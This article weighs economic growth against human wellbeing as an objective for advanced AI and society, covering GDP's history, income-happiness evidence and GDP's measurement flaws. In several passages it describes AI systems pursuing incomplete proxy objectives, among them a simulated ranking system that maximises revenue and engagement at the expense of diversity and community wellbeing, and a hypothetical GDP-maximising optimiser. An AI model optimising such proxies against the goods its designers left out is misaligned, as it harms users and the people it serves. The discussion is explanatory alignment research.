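# Economic growth or human wellbeing as the objective for advanced AI and society

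## Growth and wellbeing as objectives

People judge governments and economies by economic growth and human wellbeing, and either could serve as the goal of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. Growth is an increase in what an economy produces, and wellbeing is how well people's lives go. The two often rise together, and much economic policy assumes they will, but one can rise without the other. This difference matters more as the person, institution or machine pursuing one of them gets better at achieving it. The subject draws on economics, moral philosophy and AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

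### Objectives, optimisers and proxies

An objective is the quantity or condition that a decision-maker, human or machine, tries to bring about. An optimiser is anything that searches among options for the one that scores highest on its objective. A chess program is an optimiser, and a planning ministry that ranks budgets can act as one. A competitive market can too, because profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones close, even though nobody ranks them. People often cannot measure what they want, so they substitute something measurable, called a proxy, such as exam marks for learning or economic output for prosperity.

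*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with the legend of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches turn to gold and starves because his food turns to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell read the wish as an incomplete statement of what he wants, because it leaves out that he also wants to eat. The wish is clear, and the magic carries it out perfectly. Weaker magic that worked on only one object in ten would probably have made him rich and still let him eat.

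Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that designers of AI systems are often in the position of King Midas, whose wish left out things he valued. Designers give a system a goal and an algorithm that computes the behaviour that best achieves it. Researchers mostly work on the algorithm, assuming that better optimisation brings more value to the person or company the system serves. That is sound if the goal is complete, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it usually isn't, because designers make mistakes, some sources of value are hard to measure, and building all of them into a system is expensive.

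### GDP and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting the same thing twice, so they include a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. One way to calculate GDP is to add consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports.

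Growth is the rate at which real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation, rises. If GDP in money terms rises from 100 billion to 106 billion while prices rise by 4 per cent, growth is about 1.9 per cent.

Official figures of this kind began in the United States with a narrow purpose, which was to guide federal spending during the Great Depression. In 1932, Senator Robert La Follette had the Commerce Department report on the nation's income. He believed that federal spending could end the slump, but deciding where to spend required more information than anyone then collected, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets took full charge of the study and its text, according to the acknowledgements in the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). His "national income" is the market value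 of what a nation's people produce, minus the materials and equipment they use up in producing it. GDP is similar but doesn't subtract wear on equipment.

The size of the fall in US national income after 1929 depends on the measure used. In the bulletin *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) gave revised estimates showing that the income Americans received fell by 40 per cent, from 81.1 billion dollars in 1929 to 48.9 billion in 1932. Income produced, which also includes the savings and losses of businesses, fell by 53 per cent. After a rough allowance for falling prices, the purchasing power of the income people received may have fallen by only 25 per cent. The fall was also uneven, with wages in the basic industries down by 60 per cent and salaries by 41 per cent.

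### Kuznets's warning

The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes the warning Kuznets gave Congress in 1934 about the measure he had invented: a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above".

Kuznets's report described how people might misread national income figures, and *GDP*, an essay by Policy Research in Macroeconomics on the origins of the measure, reproduces several of his examples. People would infer from a 30 per cent fall in national income that welfare had fallen by 30 per cent, or assume that a country with twice the income of another was twice as well off. Kuznets wrote that such statements could be true only with a host of "ifs". He also distrusted the exactness of the figure, because a single definite number leads people to think that what it measures is equally simple. He listed what he had left out, starting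 with the unpaid work of family members, which he assigned to family life and not to "the business life of the nation".

People often omit the last three words, "as defined above", when they repeat Kuznets's famous sentence. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the Secretary-General appointed to recommend indicators to set beside GDP, leaves them out in *Counting What Counts* (2026). The full sentence is a warning about one particular total, but the shortened version seems to reject any attempt to infer welfare from an income figure. Kuznets seems to have hoped for a better total. In a 1937 passage, which Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* takes from Diane Coyle's history of GDP, he wished for estimates that would subtract whatever does people a disservice, including armaments. Coyle comments that he was out of tune with his times. During the Second World War,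 Kuznets himself used national income accounts to set production targets for the military and civilian sectors, as the economist Robert Fogel recounts in *Simon S. Kuznets*.

### Growth as a measure, a means and an end

People who argue about growth are often talking about different uses of it. Governments can use it to measure how the economy is doing and how large a response a slump requires. Policy Research in Macroeconomics gives an example in which GDP falls by £100 billion and each extra pound of public spending raises GDP by £2.50, so £40 billion of spending would recover the loss. This calculation does not imply that GDP measures how well people live.

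To value growth as a means is to value it because output pays for other things worth having. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts this view, crediting growth with giving governments the money for health systems, schools and infrastructure, and so indirectly contributing to longer lives, lower infant mortality and more education.

People treat growth as an end in itself when they count a rise in GDP as success whatever else happens. Few would endorse that view, and setting a target doesn't prove that someone holds it, since Kuznets's wartime targets served to win a war. A better test is how people respond when growth doesn't serve its supposed purpose. In Northern America, the UN group reports, healthy life expectancy began to stagnate in the early 2010s and fell even before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP grew strongly. That gives people a reason to re-examine policy there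 if they value growth as a means to health, but not if they value it as an end.

The distinction tends to get lost when people delegate an objective. A finance minister may want growth to fund hospitals, but if she tells an optimiser only to raise growth, its final goal is growth, whether or not the hospitals get funded.

Happiness can also be treated as a measure, a means or an end. A statistical office can use survey answers about happiness to measure how a country is faring. An employer may want contented staff because they are less likely to leave. Some moral philosophers hold that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

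### Wellbeing and aggregate wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and happiness is only one candidate. Researchers often assess it through life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

Aggregate wellbeing is the wellbeing of many people combined into one figure, by a sum, an average or another stated rule. The choice of rule matters even for small groups. Three people who rate their lives at 8, 6 and 4 have a total of 18 and an average of 6. If a fourth person joins them at 5, the total rises to 23 and the average falls to 5.75, so a planner would welcome the newcomer if the goal were the highest total but not if it were the highest average.

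The UN group treats wellbeing as partly collective, because safety and inclusion depend on trust within and between communities, which adding up individual experiences cannot capture. It therefore divides present wellbeing into eight domains, including health, security, social cohesion and people's own sense of how they are doing. These are part of a dashboard of 31 indicators that also covers peace, human rights, inequality and the resources left for later generations. A dashboard preserves the detail but doesn't show how a government should respond when one indicator rises and another falls. The group also wants statisticians to develop a few headline figures, partly because decision-makers and the public find a long list hard to use.

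### Objectives that nobody would endorse in full

If two neighbours each look after their own toddler, unpaid, GDP counts none of that work. If each starts paying the other 20,000 dollars a year to mind the other's child, GDP rises by 40,000 dollars, and both children spend their days with a neighbour instead of a parent. A government that ranked policies by GDP alone would favour a scheme to bring this about. There may be good reasons to help parents into paid work, but the rise in GDP from this exchange is not one of them.

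A market can do something similar without a ministry. Suppose several dye works share a river, and cleaning their waste water would add fifty cents to the price of each metre of cloth. Buyers pick the cheaper cloth, whose price doesn't include the damage to the river, so an owner who cleans up loses orders to those who don't. The dye pollutes the river even if every owner and buyer would rather have it clean.

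Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an AI system that ranks posts and videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure but community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so more of one thing means less of another. In their simulation, the total of all four goods rises for a while, levels off and then falls as the system keeps taking attention away from content diversity and community wellbeing. The simulation uses invented quantities, not data from a real platform, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue, citing other research, that real rankings built on engagement contribute to clickbait, misinformation and addiction.

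The minister can change her mind when she sees the result, but no single dyer can afford to, and the ranking system has no access to the goods its designer left out. A related hazard, which economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

### Why the question arises for AI

No developer is known to have trained an AI system to maximise GDP, so arguments about such a system are hypothetical. The question still arises, partly because companies give AI systems commercial goals. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that developing artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, in an economy geared towards endless growth would amount to training it to pursue exponential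 growth.

That argument skips a step, because companies train AI systems on goals they can score and sell, and customers don't buy GDP growth. Commercial goals could supply the missing step. A firm's sales revenue minus what it pays other firms for supplies is roughly its contribution to GDP. Many AI agents, each increasing its own firm's revenue, could therefore raise GDP without any of them having it as an objective, though some of that revenue would only move from one firm to another.

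Governments also defend their AI policies on economic grounds, sometimes alongside wellbeing, as the European Union does in its AI Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* states that people should be able to use AI as a tool, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". Recitals give the reasons for a law but are not operative articles, and this one neither defines wellbeing nor provides a way to measure it. The European Commission's *Recital 176* describes the purpose of the regulation itself differently, as improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The two statements are compatible, since a better market may be a means to wellbeing, but regulators can measure AI adoption far more easily than improvements in people's lives.

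AI may also lead to production that needs little human labour. According to O'Neill and colleagues, forecasts of its effect on output range from a few per cent added to GDP over a decade to "explosive" growth, in which AI speeds up the production of ideas and replaces human workers. They attribute much of this gap to disagreement over whether general intelligence is coming, which AI researchers expect and economists, with a few notable exceptions, typically do not. The UN group writes that faster productivity growth and mass unemployment could arrive together, and that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic".

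### The main positions

According to their critics O'Neill and colleagues, effective accelerationists want fast, unconstrained technological development under free markets and believe that everything good comes from growth. Policy Research in Macroeconomics defends GDP as a tool for managing recessions but objects to using it to measure wellbeing. The UN expert group would keep GDP but judge progress by equitable, inclusive and sustainable wellbeing. Its co-chair, Kaushik Basu, insists in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) that this does not mean giving up growth. Post-growth economists, including O'Neill, want wealthy countries to pursue wellbeing, social equity and environmental sustainability instead of GDP growth. Classical utilitarians hold that the right objective is the greatest total wellbeing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell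 would have people revise an AI system's objective while it operates, because they doubt that anyone can write down a complete one at the start.

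## How closely income and wellbeing move together

People who value growth as a means to wellbeing assume that lives improve as economies get richer. If income and wellbeing moved together closely enough, a government could aim for growth and expect wellbeing to follow. Researchers test this by comparing incomes with how people rate their happiness and life satisfaction.

### The case for growth

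In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth as long as they respect "inviolable human rights". His argument depends on compounding, in which each year's growth adds to the amount that grows the next year. Over a century, an income of 100 becomes about 270 if it grows by 1 per cent a year and about 725 if it grows by 2 per cent.

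Cato Unbound's *How Liberals Can Be Wrong on Growth but Right on Policy* (2019) quotes Cowen's best-known example: if the United States had grown one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standard of Mexico. At 1 per cent growth a year instead of 2, income after 120 years is about 31 per cent as high.

Compounding also explains why Cowen ranks growth above most other gains. Suppose one reform raises income by 10 per cent once, and another raises annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The growth reform catches up after about 20 years. After a century it has made people 63 per cent richer than they would have been, compared with 10 per cent for the one-off reform.

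Most of that benefit goes to people who are not yet born, so the argument depends on counting their wellbeing. According to Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it*, Cowen gives future wellbeing the same weight as present wellbeing. An economist who discounted future wellbeing at 3 per cent a year would count a benefit a century away at about 5 per cent of its size, which would remove most of the case for patience.

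Cowen measures growth by "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP. Schwarz (2019) quotes him defining it as the total value produced over a period, and Econlib describes it as including leisure and a clean environment. This broader measure makes his argument more plausible but harder to apply, since no statistical office publishes it. The Cato Institute's reviewer of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* doubts that people could even agree on what Wealth Plus means. A government that wanted to follow Cowen would probably fall back on GDP, so it would need to know how well GDP tracks wellbeing.

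### The logarithmic relation

Most researchers find from surveys that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds about as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, although the second increase takes five times as much money.

The same sum of money adds less to life satisfaction as income rises. An extra 1,000 dollars raises an income of 10,000 dollars by 10 per cent but an income of 100,000 dollars by 1 per cent, so it adds almost ten times as much to the poorer person's life satisfaction as to the richer person's.

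On a graph of wellbeing against income in dollars, the curve flattens and can look as if it has reached a ceiling. The same data form a straight line when the graph uses the logarithm of income. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, trace some claims that income stops mattering to studies that measured income in dollars instead of its logarithm.

The logarithmic relationship also makes Cowen's arithmetic less dramatic. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies income by about seven in a century. That is a little under three doublings, and each doubling adds the same amount to life satisfaction. Growth of 1 per cent a year adds about half as much life satisfaction over the century. Faster growth is still better, but at a constant growth rate life satisfaction rises by the same amount each year while income compounds.

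How much wellbeing rises with income depends on whether researchers compare richer and poorer people, richer and poorer countries, or one country at different times. A strong link in one comparison doesn't guarantee a link in another.

### Between people

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. They used more than 450,000 survey responses to yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot. Journalists and researchers quoted the threshold widely, but it was only the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

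Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones at random moments to rate how they felt right then on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across about 1.7 million reports, average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, at almost the same rate below and above $80,000. Life satisfaction also rose linearly with the logarithm of income. Killingsworth suspects that yes-or-no questions obscured the rise in earlier research, because more than 80 per cent of the answers from better-off people were already the happiest ones available.

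Killingsworth's participants were not a representative sample. He argues that this matters little because their incomes closely match US census figures and their life satisfaction follows the pattern found in representative surveys. But he studied only employed people, so we can't tell from his results what happens to people who lose their jobs.

The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found the plateau only among unhappy people. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, happiness rises with income up to about 100,000 dollars and then hardly changes. They suggest that money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. In the middle of the happiness distribution, happiness keeps rising steadily with income, and among the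 happiest 30 per cent it rises faster above 100,000 dollars than below.

These effects are small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in happiness between people. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between households on 15,000 dollars and those on 250,000, an income about four doublings higher. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache. Income correlates more strongly with life satisfaction, at 0.17, but still accounts for only about 3 per cent of the differences.

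These studies compare people who have different incomes, so they don't prove that money makes anyone happier. Killingsworth also asked participants how much they felt in control of their lives, and their answers accounted statistically for 74 per cent of the link between income and happiness. If feeling in control is what makes people happier, a rise in income that left them feeling less in control might not make them happier.

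### Between countries

Stevenson and Wolfers compared average wellbeing with GDP per head across many more countries than earlier studies had. Richer countries reported higher wellbeing, and the researchers found no income above which the link disappeared. The link was also about as steep between countries as between people in the same country. If people cared only about how their income compares with their neighbours', rich people would be happier than poor people in the same country, but people in rich countries would be no happier than people in poor ones.

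The World Happiness Report (2026) draws on the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. National averages for 2023 to 2025 range from 7.76 in Finland to 1.45 in Afghanistan. The report models these ratings across 155 countries using GDP per head and five other factors: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. With the other five held constant, each doubling of GDP per head goes with a rise of about 0.21 points. For comparison, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who have someone to count on goes with a rise of about 0.28 points.

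The 0.21 figure may understate the effect of growth, because the model holds health constant and growth can pay for better health. It may also overstate the effect, because something the researchers didn't measure could explain part of the link between GDP and wellbeing. Causation can also run the other way, since happier people tend to live longer and cope better with life's demands.

Some countries have far higher wellbeing than their incomes predict. Costa Rica ranks 4th in wellbeing, ahead of the much richer United States at 23rd. Latin American countries as a group score about half a point higher than the model predicts, a difference equivalent to more than quintupling their income. Researchers attribute this difference partly to family and social life.

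Income is a better predictor of how people rate their lives than of how they feel. With other factors held constant, GDP per head has no significant link with how often people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before. A planner's view of growth could therefore depend on which survey question they chose.

### Within one country over time

Comparing a country's income and wellbeing over time bears most directly on whether governments should pursue growth, but the evidence for this comparison is also the weakest. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer Americans, yet average happiness in the United States had stayed roughly constant as income per head rose. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox.

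*Economic growth and the human lot*, a commentary on Easterlin's later work, reports his explanation that growth makes people happier but also raises their aspirations, which makes them less happy. People's aspirations depend partly on what others earn. A worker who gets a pay rise when her colleagues don't can feel that she has got ahead. If everyone gets the same rise, she can buy more, but so can everyone she compares herself with.

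In *The happiness–income paradox revisited*, Easterlin, McVey and colleagues (2010) restated the paradox as the claim that happiness doesn't rise with a country's income over the long term, usually ten years or more. In 17 Latin American countries between 1994 and 2006, they found no relation between economic growth and changes in people's satisfaction with their finances. They also found no significant relation between growth and changes in life satisfaction in 37 countries, over periods that averaged 22 years.

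Income and wellbeing have moved together over shorter periods. When Latin American economies shrank in the late 1990s and then recovered, financial satisfaction fell and rose with them. A researcher who looked only at the recovery would conclude that growth makes people more satisfied, but the relation disappears over the whole cycle.

Their most striking cases are countries that grew very fast. Income per head was doubling in less than ten years in China and in 18 years in Chile, yet both countries had a slight, statistically insignificant fall in life satisfaction. Life satisfaction rose in South Korea, but only because it was low in the first survey, taken a few months after the country's president was assassinated. From 1990 to 2005, it declined slightly while growth averaged 5 per cent a year.

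Stevenson and Wolfers had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. They re-examined Japan, Europe and the United States and found that happiness rose with economic growth, perhaps as strongly as comparisons between countries suggest, though they acknowledged substantial uncertainty. In their view, earlier researchers had mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence that growth has no effect. Surveys from different decades are hard to compare, and a small change in the order of questions on a US survey led to large changes in reported happiness.

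Easterlin and colleagues replied that Stevenson and Wolfers had measured the short-term relation. One of Stevenson and Wolfers's main results, from 32 countries, depended on formerly communist countries that were recovering from economic collapse. Another, from 17 countries, depended entirely on Hungary and South Korea.

Both sides have a point because the expected gains in wellbeing are small. If each doubling of income adds 0.21 points, a country that grows at 3 per cent for 22 years gains only about 0.13 points more than one that grows at 1 per cent. Survey errors could easily hide a difference that small between any two countries. Survey error is a weaker explanation for China, where 15 years of growth at nearly 10 per cent should have added about 0.4 points. Across all the countries they studied, Easterlin and colleagues also found a long-term slope significantly lower than the one Stevenson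 and Wolfers typically found between countries.

Later data pose problems for both sides. The World Happiness Report lists China among the countries with the biggest gains since 2006–2010, though it uses a different question from the surveys Easterlin used. Of the 136 countries with data for both periods, 79 have improved significantly and 41 have got worse. The report's results are similar when its estimates allow for lasting differences between countries and so depend on changes within each one. This supports Stevenson and Wolfers, although annual data may still mix short-term swings with long-term trends.

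Among Western industrial countries, however, 15 have become significantly less happy and only four happier. Life ratings among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have fallen by an average of 0.86 points. By the World Happiness Report's estimate for GDP, income per head would have to rise more than sixteenfold to make up for that.

### Whether income stops mattering once needs are met

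The evidence is against an income threshold above which more money adds little to wellbeing. Stevenson and Wolfers found no such threshold when comparing countries. Killingsworth found none when comparing people, though he and his co-authors later found one among the least happy. Post-growth economists often claim that income adds little once people's needs are met, and the economist Richard Layard gave a figure in 2003, writing that a country's happiness appears not to depend on its income above 15,000 dollars per head.

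Easterlin's paradox is a different claim, although people often cite it in support of a threshold. He and his colleagues found no long-term benefit from growth in poor countries either, and saw no sign that aspirations rise less there. In *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, Clark and Senik (2010) describe the dispute as one over whether the correlation between national income growth and wellbeing is "too small to matter".

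A more modest version of the post-growth claim is easier to defend, namely that extra income keeps improving lives as countries get richer, but each improvement takes much more money. On the World Happiness Report's estimate, raising average life satisfaction by 0.1 points takes about 40 per cent more income. That is 1,200 dollars per person in a country where income per person is 3,000 dollars, and 24,000 dollars in a country where it is 60,000.

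Defenders of growth can answer that economies grow in percentages. Growth of 2 per cent a year adds as much life satisfaction in a rich country as in a poor one, even though it involves far more money. Whether that growth is worthwhile then depends on its drawbacks, such as pollution and lost leisure. If these rise with each extra dollar of output, growth becomes less worthwhile as a country gets richer. If technology keeps them down, it may not.

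*Wellbeing, choice and sustainability*, by the think tank IPPR, claims that the link between GDP growth and people's incomes has broken down too. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, it matters who gets the extra income. Suppose an economy consists of two households, one on 20,000 dollars and one on 200,000, and it grows by 10 per cent. If the richer household gets all the extra income, average life satisfaction rises by only a little over half as much as it would if both incomes rose by 10 per cent, even though GDP growth is the same. IPPR says growth can help pay for health, education and green technology, but it wants GDP to be one indicator among many.

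### Beyond the observed range

For the incomes and policies researchers have studied, growth is a reasonable but rough guide to wellbeing. It can help poor countries most, where a small amount of extra money is a large percentage gain. There is also good evidence that recessions make people less satisfied. But the correlations between growth and wellbeing are too weak to justify ranking policies by GDP alone, especially in rich countries, where changes in social support or in young people's lives can affect wellbeing more than decades of growth.

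This evidence is a much weaker guide to an economy many times richer than any today. Americans rate their lives at 6.82 out of 10 on average. If the World Happiness Report's line relating GDP per head to life ratings continued indefinitely, their average would reach 10 once GDP per head had risen about 45,000-fold. Ratings cannot go above 10, so the line has to flatten somewhere before then, but no country is rich enough to show where.

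A powerful optimiser might raise GDP in ways that no country has tried, and those might not improve wellbeing. In the countries that researchers have studied, people earned much of the income themselves, spent it on things they wanted and could often vote out governments that made their lives worse. An AI system told only to raise GDP would have no reason to preserve any of those conditions, and the correlation between income and wellbeing might not survive without them. Cowen's proposal rules out growth that violates human rights or can't be sustained, but a GDP target has neither limit.

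## Why economic growth is hard to specify

When a finance minister says she wants growth, her officials use common sense to fill in the details she leaves out. An optimiser needs them specified. "Maximise growth" doesn't settle whether total output or output per person should grow, or whether consumption matters more than output. It also leaves open whether the aim is a high growth rate or a large economy at the end, how many years count, and which prices to use when adding up different goods. Each of these choices can change which policy ranks best.

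### Choices hidden in the instruction

Suppose a country has 100 people who each produce 50,000 dollars a year, and it can admit ten migrants who would each produce 30,000, up from 20,000 at home. Admitting them raises total output by 6 per cent and lowers output per head by 3.6 per cent. A planner told to maximise total output would admit them, but one told to maximise output per head would not, even though the migrants would produce more than before and nobody else would produce less.

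The choice between consumption per person and total consumption also changes how economists judge real countries. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) compares Japan and Mexico between 1960 and 2019. Consumption per person grew sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by only 30 per cent. Total consumption therefore rose about ninefold in Mexico and about eightfold in Japan. Mexico's lead widens if extra lives also count as good in themselves. On the paper's measure, a percentage point of population growth is worth 2.7 points of growth in consumption per person on average. This lifts Mexico from the 36th percentile of 101 countries to the 88th and drops Japan to the 32nd. Adhami and colleagues claim only that the two views give very different pictures of progress, not that this is the right way to count.

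Output includes investment as well as consumption, so an economy can maximise output by saving so much that people consume little.

An economy can have a higher average growth rate than another and still end up smaller. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years ends 22 per cent larger. One that loses half its output in the first year and then grows by 8 per cent a year for nine years ends about where it began, even though its annual growth rates average 2.2 per cent. Which policy produces more growth can also depend on the period chosen. If a tax cut brings 3 per cent annual growth for ten years and 1 per cent afterwards, while a research programme brings 1 per cent for ten years and 3 per cent afterwards, the tax cut produces more total growth over any period shorter than 20 years, and the research programme produces more over any longer one.

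Measuring total output requires prices, because loaves and computers can't be added together without deciding how many loaves a computer is worth. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves and one computer in its first year, and 80 loaves and two computers in its second. A loaf costs 1 dollar in both years, but the price of a computer falls from 100 dollars to 10. At first-year prices, output rises by 40 per cent, from 200 dollars to 280. At second-year prices, it falls by 9 per cent, from 110 dollars to 100. Both calculations are correct, so the growth rate depends on which year's prices are used. Statisticians usually deal with this by updating the prices every year and linking the annual growth rates together, a method called chain-weighting.

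Market prices also depend on who has money. One limitation listed in AI Safety Book's *The Economic Engine* is that GDP equates ability to pay with social value. A yacht that sells for $1 million adds as much to GDP as 100,000 courses of medicine that sell for $10 each.

### What GDP leaves out

Even after all these choices, GDP leaves out much of what people live on and enjoy. It still excludes unpaid work at home, though *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the United States now publishes a separate account of it.

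Free goods pose a similar problem, because statisticians value a good at its price and a free good's price is zero. When people switch from paid text messages to WhatsApp, the phone companies' lost revenue lowers GDP, which doesn't count the benefit to users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that GDP can therefore fall while people become better off.

GDP also excludes the value of leisure. If everyone gave up their Saturdays to work, GDP would rise, with no deduction for the free time they lost.

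Statisticians also don't subtract the depletion of nature from GDP. A fishing fleet that doubles its catch by taking the breeding stock raises GDP that year, though there will be fewer fish to catch in later years. Pollution can even add to GDP. If a factory fouls a town's water, GDP includes both the factory's output and the bottled water that the townspeople then have to buy. Finally, GDP doesn't depend on who gets the income.

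### Putting the missing things back

Some economists have tried to add items missing from GDP while keeping a single figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. They estimate the value of a free product by finding out how much people would have to be paid to give it up.

In their largest experiment, 2,885 American Facebook users each chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for between $1 and $1,000. The researchers carried out the choice for one in every 200 participants and checked online that those who took the money stayed away, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $42 to give up Facebook for a month. Counting Facebook's benefit to users adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth from 2003 to 2017, when real GDP grew by 1.83 per cent a year.

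GDP already counts some of Facebook's activity through advertising revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay for the number of viewers, not for how much the viewers benefit, and that Wikipedia carries no advertising at all. A more serious difficulty is that the estimates are imprecise. To value a new good, the researchers need to know the price at which nobody would have wanted it. They put the welfare gain from Facebook at 231 billion dollars when they left out the smallest and largest offers, and at 1,013 billion when they included them. The sum people would accept to give up a product may also differ from how much it improves their lives, particularly if they find it hard to stop using.

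Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time*, bring in leisure, length of life and inequality. They imagine someone who will live a whole life as a random person in a given country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, work long hours or die young. They then ask what share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In the simplest version of their model, the value of a life is:

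lifetime utility = e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of time spent on leisure and home production, and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The constant ū sets how much being alive is worth compared with consuming more.

The results for France show how much the choice of measure can matter. In 2005, French GDP per person was 67 per cent of the American figure, and consumption per person was only 60 per cent. But French people lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and had more equal consumption. Each of these differences adds roughly 10 percentage points to the consumption figure, which brings French welfare to 92 per cent of the American level.

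Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow study in most detail, GDP per person has a correlation of 0.98 with their measure of welfare, yet the median gap between the two is about 35 per cent. The correlation is high despite these gaps because incomes differ so much between countries that even large errors barely change the ranking. GDP is therefore good enough for telling a rich country from a poor one, but unreliable for choosing between two policies that affect working hours or health.

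Counting length of life can also change how much growth is worth pursuing. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) shows that as people get richer, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. People would then choose more safety over more consumption, and the best growth rate could be well below the fastest possible.

Jones and Klenow's measure also involves hidden choices. In their main version, a year of life in the poorest countries has so little value that living for 80 years rather than 50 makes little difference to measured welfare. They say this seems extreme, and the difference becomes substantial if they value the lost years by American standards instead. An optimiser given the main version would gain little by saving lives in the poorest countries. The measure applies one set of preferences to everyone and leaves out illness, the environment, public safety and political freedom.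 In their online appendix, Jones and Klenow add that it captures transitions poorly because it uses data from a single year.

### Growth as a weighted average

These repairs assume that real consumption is a sound measure that leaves some things out. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that the measure itself is unsound. In his main examples, people consume everything they produce, so real GDP equals real consumption.

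Real growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, each weighted by its share of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

If a good takes 20 per cent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 per cent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth.

The average tracks how well off people are if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that anyone whose budget doubles wants twice as much of everything. Rich and poor people then divide their spending in the same way, and prices reflect how much everyone values a little more of each good. Measured growth then equals the growth of a single index of how well off people are, and the order in which goods become plentiful doesn't affect it. If good A adds 1 per cent and good B adds 2 per cent, the total is about 3 per cent whichever comes first.

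Real people don't meet these conditions. For example, Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. As people get richer, their spending shares shift, so the weight each good gets in measured growth depends on which goods have already become plentiful. Measured growth therefore depends on the path an economy takes as well as where it ends up. Trammell says specialists have long understood this, but many other economists have forgotten it.

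### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example begins with an economy that produces only food, and its output grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and once people have a reasonable supply of them, the quantity grows by 1 per cent a year. People can enjoy each good only up to a limit in a day, however much of it they have.

Before the invention, GDP grows by 5 per cent a year. Afterwards, food quickly becomes plentiful and an extra meal is soon worth very little, while extra music keeps its value for longer, so people shift their spending towards music. When each good takes half of spending, measured growth is 3 per cent. When music takes 90 per cent, growth is 1.4 per cent, and it eventually falls almost to 1 per cent.

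Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music too. Once growth has settled near 1 per cent, measured GDP rises 2.7-fold in a century. Without the invention, growth in food alone would have raised it about 130-fold. Trammell and Jones (2026) describe the same result in *When GDP Misleads*: if nobody invents quartets, GDP can eventually be higher by any amount, even though people are worse off.

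If the quartets later disappear, measured GDP falls further. People then have the same food as they would if quartets had never existed, but GDP is lower.

A calculation with simple values for Trammell's utility function, in which enjoyment of each good is 1 − 1/(1 + quantity), shows how much the route can matter. Suppose food rises from 1 unit to 9 and quartets rise from none to 1 unit. If the quartets come first, they raise measured GDP about 3.5-fold and the extra food then raises it about 2.5-fold, so GDP grows by a factor of about 8.6 overall. If the food comes first, it raises GDP ninefold, and the quartets then raise it about ninefold again because people with that much food value quartets far more relative to food. GDP then grows by a factor of about 81, even though the final quantities of food and quartets are the same.

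### Countries, periods and technology paths

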